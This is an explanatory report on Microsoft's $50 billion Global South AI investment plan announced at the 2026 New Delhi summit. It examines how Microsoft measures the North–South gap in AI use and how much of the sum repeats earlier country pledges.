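# Microsoft's $50 billion plan for AI in the Global South

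## What did Microsoft announce in New Delhi?

On 18 February 2026 Microsoft said it was "on pace to invest" $50 billion by the end of the decade in spreading artificial intelligence (AI) to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. It announced the five-part programme at the India AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers in New Delhi.

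Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, set out the plan in a joint blog post, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*. Smith made the same case on stage at the summit the next day. Their starting point is that people in the Global North (the mostly rich countries outside the Global South) use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the South. Microsoft estimated that 28.8% of working-age people in the North and 16.2% in the South were using AI by the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

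### What "on pace" means

The phrase is a projection from a recent rate of spending. Smith and Crampton say Microsoft invested more than $8 billion in data centres for the South in its previous fiscal year, which ended in June 2025, and more than $2 billion in programmes for schools, nonprofits and training. They do not show how they calculated the $50 billion, but Microsoft could reach it in five years by continuing to spend about $10 billion a year.

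The announcement is therefore weaker than a pledge. No government or other party can hold Microsoft to the total, and there is no fund to which a ministry or charity could apply. The programmes include some grants and donated software, but about four-fifths of the previous year's spending went on data centres, from which Microsoft sells services.

Much of the press hardened the phrase. Deccan Herald (2026) reported that Microsoft "will invest" the money. For CNN, Ziady, in *Microsoft pledges $50 billion to tackle AI inequality*, began with "on track to invest" and a few paragraphs later had a "commitment". Smith's own spoken version was "on pace to spend", with the end of the decade as the deadline, as DT Next quoted him. (The automatic transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026) has "by the end of this year", which is a transcription error.)

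Smith told NDTV that the investment would come "between now and the end of the decade", but the blog post gives no start year, yearly totals or split by country. He confirmed that the sum includes the $17.5 billion for India that Microsoft had announced two months earlier. Ziady compares the $50 billion with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft put into data centres in a single year, more than half of it in the United States.

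The programme itself consists of the following:

1. **Infrastructure.** Microsoft builds data centres to serve the South and works with local network companies towards a goal of extending internet access to 250 million people there.
2. **Technology and skills.** It donates or discounts software for schools and nonprofits and trains people to use AI, with a new scheme for two million teachers in India.
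3. **Languages.** It supports the collection of text and speech in poorly served languages, and the testing of AI systems in them, because those systems work less reliably outside English.
4. **Local projects.** It applies AI to problems that communities in the South identify, chiefly in farming, and is starting a food security project in Kenya.
5. **Measurement.** It tracks where people use AI and shares the data, including with the World Bank for a planned index of AI adoption.

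The parts of the plan differ greatly in size, although Microsoft gives them equal prominence. The only sum Smith and Crampton name for languages is a $5.5 million call for African language data and models, which Microsoft runs with other organisations. That is less than a thousandth of one year's data centre spending.

### The summit

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the meeting from 16 to 21 February (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). It was the fourth in a series, after Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Smith called the New Delhi meeting the first in the Global South. The British summit had focused on the dangers of the most advanced models. India wanted to discuss who would benefit from them, and to present itself as a leader of the countries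 that feared being left out. Fortune (2026) reported that many people there hoped for a way to keep the gains from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. Microsoft's position was slightly odd, because it was offering to help close a divide that worried delegates partly because of American companies like itself.

At first, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. Vikaspedia, an Indian government information site, later counted 91. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) treats digital infrastructure and affordable connectivity as preconditions for AI, much as Microsoft does. It also takes note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for widening access to basic AI resources. Both the declaration and the charter are voluntary. Fortune described the week as "big on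 investment, thinner on binding commitments".

Smith complained that these summits were "islands", unconnected to the ones before or after. He asked for clear goals, common measurements and a yearly check on whether the world had made twelve months of progress. That is a sensible standard, but Microsoft's headline figure does not yet meet it. Without yearly totals or a list of countries, outsiders cannot tell in 2027 or 2028 whether the company is on pace.

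### AI diffusion

Smith and Crampton write of "AI diffusion", the spread of AI use through a population. Microsoft also uses the term for a statistic, which its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. Generative AI products are software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code on request. Any company's product can count. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the estimates, lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek alongside Microsoft's Copilot.

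Building better AI models is separate from getting people to use them. Microsoft's first diffusion report, introduced in *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), has separate indices for frontier models and for infrastructure. The United States leads the world in both, but in the second half of 2025 it ranked 24th in AI use, at 28.3% of working-age people. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) concludes that such leadership does not by itself bring broad adoption.

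A better model doesn't help someone who has no internet connection. Misra and colleagues describe a funnel in which people need electricity to get online, a connection to acquire basic digital skills, and those skills to make much use of AI, with some of the population dropping out at each stage. The first two parts of Microsoft's programme address the upper stages of that funnel. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in wider use of AI, since it rents out computing power and sells software.

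The two activities are not fully separate. In South Korea, AI use rose from 25.9% to 30.7% between the first and second halves of 2025, the largest gain anywhere. Microsoft attributes this partly to models becoming much better at Korean. On the national university entrance test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Government policy and a craze for AI-made cartoon images came in the same year, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the models' better Korean. Still, for a language that models handle badly, improving the model may well be the quickest way to get more people using AI, and the third part of the programme is based on that idea.

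### The comparison with electricity

Smith based his speech on a comparison between AI and electricity. He described both as general-purpose technologies, which spread across the economy, are used in every industry and raise productivity. The first power plant began operating in lower Manhattan 144 years earlier, but 700 million people still have no electricity. Countries with electricity prospered, and those without it fell behind. Smith argued that an unequal spread of AI would widen the economic gap again, while an equal spread could help close it.

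The blog post said that unequal access to electricity "exacerbated" a gap between North and South that was already growing. On stage, Smith went further and said the economic divide resulted, "more than anything else", from a divide in technology. He offered no evidence for this stronger claim, which is doubtful. Poor countries also lacked electricity because they could not pay for grids, and colonial rule, schooling and the quality of government may explain part of the divide.

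Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the figures for AI. Misra and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.83 between a country's output per person and its share of AI users, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Generative AI is far too new to have made the leading countries rich, so for now the correlation mostly reflects wealth leading to AI use. Smith's parallel assumes that AI use will in turn lead to wealth, which the correlation does not establish.

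The parallel with electricity may be too gloomy about how fast AI could spread, since AI can reach any phone that is already online, whereas electricity needed a wire to every house. But lack of electricity also keeps people from using AI, because they can't charge a phone without it. Smith had made this point at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024. GZERO Media reported him saying that constant talk of AI as the next thing does the Global South "a tremendous disservice" while many people there lack electricity and devices.

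The hopeful part of Smith and Crampton's argument is that AI offers "a real prospect for catch-up economic growth", in which a poorer country grows faster than rich ones by adopting technology that others have already developed. They say this depends on countries deploying AI broadly and on a young and growing population using it well. They add that it "might" be the biggest such opportunity of the century. They don't estimate how much growth to expect, where or by when, so the claim is hard to test.

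### Which countries count as the Global South?

No authority defines the term "Global South". DT Next explains it as newly industrialised or developing countries. Knobloch adds in *Microsoft*, a news report for the German site heise, that these countries lie mostly in the Southern Hemisphere. That is misleading because India, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan are north of the equator, while Australia and New Zealand belong to the Global North.

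Writers who need a list of Global South countries usually use one of two. UN Trade and Development divides the world largely by region and counts as developing Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The World Bank sorts economies by income per person into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high-income groups. At the time of the announcement, the high-income group began at a little under $14,000 a year. People often treat "Global South" and "low- and middle-income countries" as the same thing, but the UN list includes some high-income economies and leaves out some low- and middle-income ones. The table gives a few examples, with output per person from Misra and colleagues in the last column.

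| Economy | UN Trade and Development | World Bank group, February 2026 | GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Developing | High income | $80,196 |
| Saudi Arabia | Developing | High income | $32,094 |
| Chile | Developing | High income | $17,068 |
| India | Developing | Lower-middle income | $2,481 |
| Portugal | Developed | High income | $27,331 |
| Albania | Developed | Upper-middle income | $8,575 |

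The Gulf states belong to the Global South by region but not by income. Microsoft itself counts the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia among the high-income economies in its January 2026 report.

Microsoft does not list the countries it counts as the Global South in the blog post or in its diffusion reports of January and May 2026, although both reports give separate averages for North and South. Those averages suggest that it places China in the South. In the first quarter of 2026, they were 27.5% for the North, 15.4% for the South and 17.8% for the world. If Microsoft weights them by population, roughly 80% of the people measured must be in the South. China alone has close to a fifth of the world's working-age population, so the North could not include it as well as Europe and the United States.

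The same arithmetic cannot show whether Microsoft counts the Gulf states as part of the Global South, because their populations are too small to noticeably change a world average. Including them hardly affects the gap in AI use, but it could matter a good deal for the $50 billion, because a small, rich country can take a large share of data centre spending. Smith and Crampton include the Middle East in their $8 billion of infrastructure "serving the Global South" without naming the countries, so part of the total may be going to states richer than Portugal. CNN's description of the money as help for "lower-income countries" goes beyond what Microsoft wrote.

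## How large is the gap in AI use, and how is it measured?

Microsoft has published four pairs of figures for AI use in the Global North and South, the earliest for the first half of 2025. Juan Lavista Ferres, the company's chief data scientist, released the latest pair on Microsoft's *AI for Good* blog on 21 September 2026. The gap in that pair is 12.6 percentage points, as the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026) reported. The ratio in the last column is the North's figure divided by the South's.

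| Period | North | South | World | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown every time it has been measured, while the ratio has barely changed. Over the whole period, use grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. Because the North started from a higher level, similar percentage growth added more points there.

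### Is the divide widening?

Microsoft compares gains in percentage points, which can mislead because most readers would take "twice as fast" to mean twice the growth rate. In January it wrote that adoption in the North had grown "almost twice as fast" as in the South. The gains were 1.8 and 1.0 points, but the growth rates were 7.9% and 7.6%. In May it wrote "more than twice as fast", when the gains were 2.8 and 1.3 points and the growth rates were 11% and 9%.

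When Smith and Crampton wrote in February that the divide "continues to widen", Microsoft had published only the first two rows of the table. The gap had grown by 0.8 of a point and the ratio was unchanged. Their claim was true in points and has stayed true since, but the South has hardly fallen further behind in proportion. (Their other phrase, that use in the North is "roughly twice" that in the South, rounds 1.75 up generously.)

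The gap in percentage points is the better measure for counting people. Out of every 100 people of working age, the North now has about 13 more AI users than the South, up from 10. But a gap in points nearly always widens while a technology is new. If one country goes from 20% to 40% and another from 10% to 20%, the gap doubles even though use grew equally fast in both. The gap starts to close only when the leading country has few people left to reach. The ratio of the two rates is more useful for judging whether the South is catching up, and so far it shows the South neither catching up nor falling far behind. The ratio's small dip in the latest quarter is within rounding error.

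If AI use in the South keeps adding percentage points at its pace since early 2025, it will reach 22.9% in the second half of 2028. The North was at that level in early 2025, so the South would be more than three years behind. This is only a straight-line projection, and growth could easily speed up or stall.

The choice of measure also changes which countries seem to be doing well. Microsoft's January report ranks countries by points gained, and the ten biggest gainers were all high-income economies, led by South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The May report ranks them by percentage growth since the first half of 2025. South Korea still comes first, but Thailand is second with 36%, and Mongolia, Laos, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Cambodia are in the top fifteen. No country in sub-Saharan Africa appears on either list.

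The two averages also don't show how much AI use overlaps between countries in the North and South. Misra and colleagues estimate that AI use in the first half of 2025 was 21% in Vietnam, 20% in Colombia and 19% in South Africa, all higher than Japan's 17%. It was 6% in Bangladesh and below 5% in Cambodia. Because roughly four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South, Microsoft's averages imply that about two-thirds of AI users live there too.

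### How Microsoft makes the estimate

Nobody counts AI users worldwide, so Microsoft observes what some Windows users do and scales the result up to whole populations to get an estimate it calls AI User Share. Misra and colleagues, who work at the company's AI for Good Lab, summarise it as three numbers multiplied together: the percentage of Microsoft users who use AI, the percentage of the population with a desktop device, and a factor for mobile phones. The full calculation has a few more steps.

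The measure starts with telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless their owners opt out. The data show visits to 19 AI services, including some from outside the United States, such as Russia's GigaChat and China's ERNIE Bot. Microsoft leaves out people who use the Microsoft product for less than 90 minutes a month, about three minutes a day, but sets no minimum for AI use. The threshold is meant to exclude people who hardly use the computer, or who do most of their browsing on another device, because they would lower the AI figure.

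In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users opt out of sending data. Where the opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the global one:

*adjusted share = country's share × r + global share × (1 − r)*

Here *r* is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If 30% of a country's observed users visit AI sites, the global figure is 20%, and the country's opt-in rate is half the average, Microsoft would use 25%. Microsoft doesn't adjust the figures for countries with above-average opt-in rates.

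The next step is to allow for people who have no computer. Microsoft takes the number of active Windows devices in a country and divides it by Windows' share of the market, which gives an estimate of all PCs and tablets. It divides that by the working-age population to get devices per person. Then it puts the result on a scale from 0.1 to 1:

*device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country − lowest) ÷ (90th percentile − lowest)*

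All three terms in the brackets are devices per person. The country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1, and a country at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of countries exceed, gets 1. So the factor is a country's position on this scale, although the summary formula describes it as the percentage of people with a computer. If the lowest country had 2 devices per 100 people and the 90th percentile were 82, a country with 10 would get a factor of 0.19. Misra and colleagues added the floor of 0.1 because without it the estimates for countries with very few computers could be "unrealistically low".

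Multiplying the adjusted share by the device factor gives the share of the population that uses AI on a computer. To include phone use, Microsoft uses each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from StatCounter, a web analytics company. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead.

In a hypothetical country, 10% of working-age people use AI on a computer, and phones carry 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers. The method therefore estimates that 15% use AI on a phone. The sum of the two, 25%, counts twice anyone who uses AI on both devices. Misra and colleagues assume that the two habits are statistically independent, so the overlap is 10% of 15%, or 1.5%. Subtracting it gives an AI User Share of 23.5%.

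### Where the estimate is weak

In that example, Microsoft has no data on phone use. It assumes that people split their AI use between phone and computer as they split their web use in general, and that people who own only a phone adopt AI much as computer owners do. In a poor country, computer owners are likely to be richer and better educated than everyone else, so the second assumption could overstate AI use there. On the other hand, desktop data can't show a surge of AI use inside phone apps. Misra and colleagues concede that the assumptions are "difficult to validate".

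People who use AI on a computer are surely more likely than others to use it on a phone too. Misra and colleagues accept this and expect the overlap to cause only a slight overestimate, but the error could be much larger. In the invented country, the total would be 15% rather than 23.5% if every desktop user also used AI on a phone.

This affects the gap between North and South because poorer countries rely more on phones. For example, a rich country might have a desktop share of 18% and a mobile factor of 0.8, and a poor one a share of 4% and a factor of 3. Microsoft's method gives them 29.8% and 15.5%, close to the real averages. If desktop and mobile users overlapped completely, the figures would be 18% and 12%. The gap would shrink from 14 points to 6, and the ratio from 1.9 to 1.5. The true gap must lie between these two results, since complete overlap is as unrealistic as overlap no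 greater than chance.

Two other steps also shrink the measured gap between countries. The device floor raises the figures for places with the fewest computers. Blending pulls countries towards the global average, which lowers the figures for European countries where AI use is heavy but few people share data. The treatment of overlap probably widens the gap, so it isn't clear whether 12.6 points is too high or too low. The direction of change within a country is more reliable, because the scaling for phones doesn't alter the trend in the desktop data.

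#### Regional averages in Africa

Microsoft makes a separate estimate only for countries with at least two million people and enough data. It groups the others with their neighbours and gives every member of the group the same figure. Of the 147 economies in the technical paper, 36 have a shared figure, and 29 of those are in sub-Saharan Africa. Only 12 countries in the region have their own estimates, including Kenya and South Africa.

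The 29 include Nigeria, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania, the four most populous countries in the region. Nigeria, Niger, Ghana and Mali all have the same figure for the first half of 2025, 8.71%, although output per person is about two and a half times as high in Nigeria as in Niger. Ethiopia, Somalia and Uganda share a figure of 6.37%, which would mean that an implausible 66% of Ugandans with internet access use AI.

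If a training scheme or a new network raised AI use in Nigeria, the gain would appear only as a small rise in the combined figure for a dozen West African countries. Unless Microsoft has since collected enough data for separate estimates, it cannot use this measure to tell whether its programme is working in most of the countries where AI use is lowest.

#### China

Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is also limited in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. China matters by far the most because it has close to a quarter of the South's working-age population, assuming that Microsoft counts it there. An error of four points for China would therefore move the South's average by about one point, which is more than the gap grew between the first and second halves of 2025.

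The technical paper has two figures for China. The country table lists 15.4%, an average of data going back to late 2024. A rolling three-month estimate rises from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its popular model in January 2025. At 20%, China would have more than 195 million users. The list of 19 services includes DeepSeek but omits Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, which is made by TikTok's owner ByteDance.

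The China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes the country's official internet statistics, produced a much higher number from a survey. It estimated that 515 million people in China were using generative AI in June 2025. Although some of them are younger than 15 or older than 64, putting that figure into Microsoft's average would raise the South's figure by about six points, more than half the gap at the time. This doesn't show that the gap was really so small, because surveys might give higher figures for the North as well. But any statement about AI use in the Global South depends heavily on China, where Microsoft cannot observe use well.

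#### The UAE and Singapore

The two countries with the highest AI use are hard to classify as North or South. AI use reached 73.3% in the UAE and 64.3% in Singapore in the second quarter of 2026. Both are rich economies in regions that people often assign to the South, and Microsoft's reports don't say which group it puts them in. The Thai news agency InfoQuest gives the United States, South Korea, Japan, Israel and New Zealand as examples of the North, but these examples include neither country.

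The two countries together have about 13 million working-age people, so counting both in the South rather than the North would narrow the gap by at most about 0.7 points.

### What other measures find

Other sources agree that people in richer countries use AI more, but they disagree about how much more and about which countries lead.

Surveys provide a direct check on Microsoft's method, at least in Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI in 2025. Denmark had the highest share, at 48%, and Italy was near the bottom, at 20%. Microsoft's estimates for the second half of that year are 28.7% for Denmark and 27.8% for Italy. Survey answers depend on people's memory and on what they think counts as AI, but that can hardly explain why the two countries are 28 points apart in the survey and only about one point apart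 in Microsoft's estimates. Misra and colleagues describe Denmark's AI use as low for its income. It seems more likely that their estimate is too low, possibly because of the blending with the global average, though they don't give Denmark's opt-in rate.

The World Bank has used web traffic instead. In 2024 its economists Yan Liu and He Wang ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Their ranking broadly agrees with that of Misra and colleagues on Singapore, the United States and Canada, but it puts Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top. Misra and colleagues attribute this to small populations, where a few heavy users can distort the figures. The Bank's update for 2025 found a much steeper divide than Microsoft does. About a quarter of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against roughly 5% in middle-income countries and under 1% in low-income ones.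 Part of the difference is that ChatGPT is not available in China, where people use other products that Microsoft's measure includes.

Misra and colleagues also cite Google searches for "ChatGPT" to support their finding that people in many developing countries are keen to use AI. They report exceptionally high search interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. However, their own estimates of AI use in Sri Lanka and Peru are fairly low, even among people who are online. The searches are weak support for the finding because they may reflect curiosity more than use.

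OpenAI's data on its own users are more encouraging. The company reported in September 2025 that ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Because that growth started from a very low base, the gap in percentage points could still be widening. The faster growth is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's 2025 figures, which show AI use growing at almost the same percentage rate in the North and South, although the two companies group countries differently and cover different months.

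The gap in how much people use AI may be wider than the gap in how many people use it. AI User Share counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with it all day. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published figures in September 2025 that compare each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. The ratio was about 4.6 for Singapore and 0.27 for India, a difference of 17 to 1. In Microsoft's estimates for the same year, the difference is about 4 to 1. Claude is one product among many and is especially popular with programmers, so 17 to 1 is probably too high for AI in general. Still, a programme could bring many new users online without closing most of the gap in how much people use AI.

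### Data from GitHub and Azure, and the World Bank's index

Better measurement is the fifth part of Microsoft's programme. Smith and Crampton say the company is increasing its investment in research and data sharing, but they don't name a sum. They describe two sources of data. One is GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, where public projects show which AI models developers build into their software. The other is Azure Foundry, a cloud service for building AI applications, from which Microsoft can share usage figures, aggregated to protect customers' privacy.

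Microsoft is contributing to the Global AI Adoption Index, which the World Bank is developing. In February 2026, Smith and Crampton called the index "forthcoming" but did not say when it would be published, what else it would include or how the Bank would weight its parts. Their description is not enough to judge whether it will be a better guide than AI User Share. GitHub already supplies data to the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to the Global Innovation Index of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency.

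Code can show whether people in a country are building AI products, which AI User Share does not measure. Smith and Crampton count 24 million Indian developers on GitHub, the second-largest national community, and rank India second in contributions to public generative AI projects. Yet Misra and colleagues estimate that only 14% of working-age Indians used AI in the first half of 2025, slightly below the world average. Ranking countries by totals favors large ones, so India's high rank partly reflects its size. Its 24 million developers are less than 2% of its population.

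Counts of code are also becoming harder to interpret. Uploads of code changes to GitHub rose 78% in a year worldwide and 129% in Japan, according to Microsoft's May report. Much of the new code comes from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. Merged code contributions linked to such agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. A country's uploads could therefore double without more people writing software.

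Azure Foundry data cover only Microsoft's own customers, a narrower base than that of AI User Share. A start-up in Nairobi that runs a free Chinese model on its own computer would not appear in the Azure data, and would appear in the GitHub data only if it published its code. This could matter a good deal in Africa, where Microsoft estimated in January that use of DeepSeek was two to four times as high as in other regions.

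Microsoft is measuring a gap that its own programme is supposed to help close. It publishes a dataset with its reports, so anyone can recalculate the ratios and growth rates. But the telemetry is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the first step or test the adjustments for opt-in rates. The World Bank's index could make the figures more independent if the Bank combined Microsoft's data with household surveys and data from other AI companies. Misra and colleagues suggest adding phone app data from firms such as Sensor Tower, which would replace some of the guesswork about phones with observation.

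## How much of the $50 billion is new, and how does it relate to earlier country pledges?

By February 2026 Microsoft had probably already announced between $24 billion and $32 billion of the $50 billion, based on a rough sum of its country pledges. The range depends mainly on whether Microsoft counts the Gulf states as part of the Global South. At the summit Smith said the total included the $17.5 billion for India, but he did not go through the company's other pledges. Microsoft publishes much less about its spending in the Global South than about AI use there.

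That leaves $18 billion to $26 billion that Microsoft had not announced before. This isn't necessarily extra spending, because the company would spend close to $50 billion if it carried on as before.

### How the sum reaches $50 billion

Smith and Crampton don't explain how they calculated the $50 billion. The simplest reading of "on pace" is that they multiplied Microsoft's spending in fiscal 2025 (the year to June 2025) by five. That spending was about $8 billion for data centres and $2 billion for programmes.

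Microsoft may not have to raise its annual spending in the Global South to meet the pledge, depending on when the decade ends. In its announcement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Microsoft puts "the end of this decade" in 2029, and its larger India pledge also ends that year. Counting from January 2026, that leaves four years, so Microsoft would have to spend $12.5 billion a year, a quarter more than its earlier rate of $10 billion. If the decade ends in 2030, Microsoft can meet the pledge by continuing to spend $10 billion a year.

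The $50 billion could also include money spent before the announcement. Smith told NDTV that the investment would come "between now and the end of the decade", which suggests it doesn't. But Microsoft has combined past and future spending in one figure before. The $15.2 billion it announced for the UAE in November 2025 included $7.3 billion for 2023 to 2025, a period that was nearly over.

A smaller uncertainty is whether all the data centres are in the Global South. Smith and Crampton describe them as "serving the Global South". Most probably are there, since the two mention new infrastructure in India, Mexico, Africa, South America, Southeast Asia and the Middle East, but a site in southern Europe that handles traffic from North Africa might also count.

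#### Donations and discounts

The $2 billion for programmes covers cash grants, donated technology, training and discounts on Microsoft's products. Donated technology and discounts are harder to value than cash, and Smith and Crampton don't explain how Microsoft values them.

Suppose a school pays $40 for a cloud service that normally costs $100. Microsoft could record the $60 of revenue it gave up as an investment. But its cloud business had a gross margin of 65% in the quarter to June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026), so supplying $100 worth of services costs it about $35 on average. Microsoft could then report a $60 investment on a sale that earned it about $5. If it gave the service away, a donation worth $100 would cost it about $35. And if the school would never have paid the full price, Microsoft didn't give up any revenue.

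Actual costs vary a lot by product. Another copy of Word costs almost nothing to supply, while AI services use expensive chips. Microsoft may also be counting some costs twice, because donated cloud services run in data centres whose construction costs may already be included in the $8 billion.

None of this could change the $50 billion much. Even if all the programme money were discounts that cost Microsoft nothing, the data centres would still make up four-fifths of the total. The valuation matters more when comparing the $2 billion with an aid budget, which is mostly cash.

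### What Microsoft has promised each country

Microsoft usually makes its pledges one country at a time. The table lists the main ones since 2024, with local currencies converted at the exchange rates of the time.

| Country | Announced | Amount | Period | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | April 2024 | $1.7 billion | Four years | Data centres, training |
| Malaysia | May 2024 | $2.2 billion | Four years | Data centres, training, cybersecurity, a national AI centre |
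| Thailand | May 2024 | No sum given | None given | Cloud and AI |
| Kenya | May 2024 | $1 billion, led by the Emirati company G42 | None given | A data centre, training, connectivity |
| Mexico | September 2024 | $1.3 billion | Three years | Data centres, training |
| Brazil | September 2024 | 14.7 billion reais ($2.7 billion) | Three years | Data centres, training |
| India | January 2025 | $3 billion | Two years | Data centres, training |
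| South Africa | March 2025 | 5.4 billion rand ($0.3 billion) | To the end of 2027 | Data centres |
| UAE | November 2025 | $15.2 billion | 2023 to 2029 | Data centres, running costs, shares in G42 |
| India | December 2025 | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Data centres, training, running costs |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait | September 2026 | Over $10 billion | To 2030 | Data centres, wider operations |

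The sums differ in kind. Microsoft's pledges for Indonesia (Microsoft, 2024) and Malaysia (Microsoft, 2024) cover both infrastructure and AI training, for 840,000 and 200,000 people respectively, but neither announcement breaks down the money between infrastructure and training. For Thailand, Fortune (2024) reported only a promise of "significant commitments". Microsoft described the South African money as "additional" to what it was already investing there. In Kenya, most of the first $1 billion was to come from G42 and its partners, so little of it may be Microsoft's own money.

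The UAE announcement is the most detailed. From 2026 to 2029, Microsoft plans more than $5.5 billion of capital expenditure (lasting assets such as buildings, chips and cables) and almost $2.4 billion for local running costs and the cost of the services it sells. Those costs are therefore about 30% of the planned spending. The earlier $7.3 billion also includes $1.5 billion that Microsoft paid for a minority stake in G42.

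India's $17.5 billion has no such breakdown, but Microsoft says it covers "ongoing operations", including a workforce of more than 22,000. At an assumed $50,000 per employee a year, the payroll would come to $4.4 billion over four years, or a quarter of the pledge. Many of these employees develop products such as Copilot Studio and Azure AI Search for customers worldwide. Microsoft has been in India for more than three decades and would have to pay its engineers there even without a Global South programme.

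The $10 billion that Microsoft spent in fiscal 2025 went to data centres and to programmes for schools, nonprofits and training, which don't obviously include engineers' wages. But Smith said that the $50 billion included India's $17.5 billion, without excluding the part for operations. If he meant all of it, the $50 billion covers more kinds of spending than the past total from which Microsoft seems to have projected it, so Microsoft could reach it more easily.

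### Which pledges overlap?

Microsoft's two pledges to India are separate. In January 2025, the company announced $3 billion over two years (Microsoft, 2025), which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described in Microsoft's *Satya Nadella's India Visit 2025* (2025) as money for infrastructure and skilling. In December, it pledged $17.5 billion "on top of" the $3 billion, which it expected to finish spending by the end of 2026. Deccan Herald also treats the pledges as separate. Microsoft has therefore promised India $20.5 billion for 2025 to 2029, with the two pledges overlapping in 2026. Smith named only the larger pledge as part of the $50 billion, so it is unclear whether any of the $3 billion left unspent in February 2026 also counts.

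Microsoft's UAE and Gulf pledges almost certainly overlap. Smith told Reuters in September 2026 that Microsoft planned to invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait between then and 2030 (Geo News, *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience*, 2026). He said the company was keeping all the investments it had planned before the Iran war began in February, "and we're in fact adding to them". Those earlier plans must include the $7.9 billion for the UAE from 2026 to 2029.

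If Microsoft spends that $7.9 billion evenly, it had about $6.5 billion left when Smith spoke, so roughly $3.5 billion of the Gulf figure would be new. That would have to cover Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, anything extra for the UAE, and perhaps the whole of 2030. Some of it may not be new either, since Microsoft already had plans in Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If the Gulf figure came on top of the remaining $6.5 billion, the four countries would get at least $16.5 billion from September 2026 onwards, but Smith's account makes that unlikely.

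Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on undersea and overland cables across the Middle East by 2030. Geo News mentions this separately and doesn't say whether it is part of the $10 billion.

Microsoft's 2024 pledge of $2.2 billion to Malaysia "builds on" a programme from April 2021 that already included plans for the company's first data centre region there (a group of nearby data centres that customers use as one location). It is unclear from the announcement whether the $2.2 billion includes the money for that region. Part of the $50 billion may therefore pay for a project that Microsoft first announced five years before the summit.

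### How much was already announced?

This estimate covers January 2026 to December 2029 and assumes that Microsoft spends each pledge evenly over its own period. It includes all of the $17.5 billion pledged to India and what remained of the first $3 billion pledged there. It excludes Kenya, because G42 leads that investment, and Thailand, because that pledge has no stated sum.

| | Gulf states counted | Gulf states left out |
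|---|---|---|
| India, both pledges | $19.0 billion | $19.0 billion |
| UAE | $7.9 billion | – |
| Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa | $4.8 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Total announced by February 2026 | $31.7 billion | $23.8 billion |
| Added for the Gulf in September 2026 | $3.5 billion | – |
| Left for everything else | $14.8 billion | $26.2 billion |

Microsoft had therefore announced between 48% and 63% of the $50 billion before the summit. The assumption of even spending has little effect on this range because the big pledges to India and the UAE cover the same four years. If Microsoft had already spent all of the older pledges by the end of 2025, the totals would fall to $17.5 billion and $25.4 billion. Smith has confirmed only the $17.5 billion, which is 35% of the $50 billion.

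Including or excluding the Gulf makes the largest difference. Smith and Crampton include the Middle East in their $8 billion for data centres, so the first column is probably more accurate.

#### What is left for other countries

On that basis, about $15 billion remains for Nigeria, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Egypt, Vietnam and more than a hundred other countries, and for any further projects in countries that already have pledges. It also has to pay for most of the software donations, discounts and training. If those continue at $2 billion a year, they will take up to $8 billion over the four years, although the country pledges already include some of the training. That could leave only about $7 billion for data centres everywhere else, less than the UAE alone is due to get.

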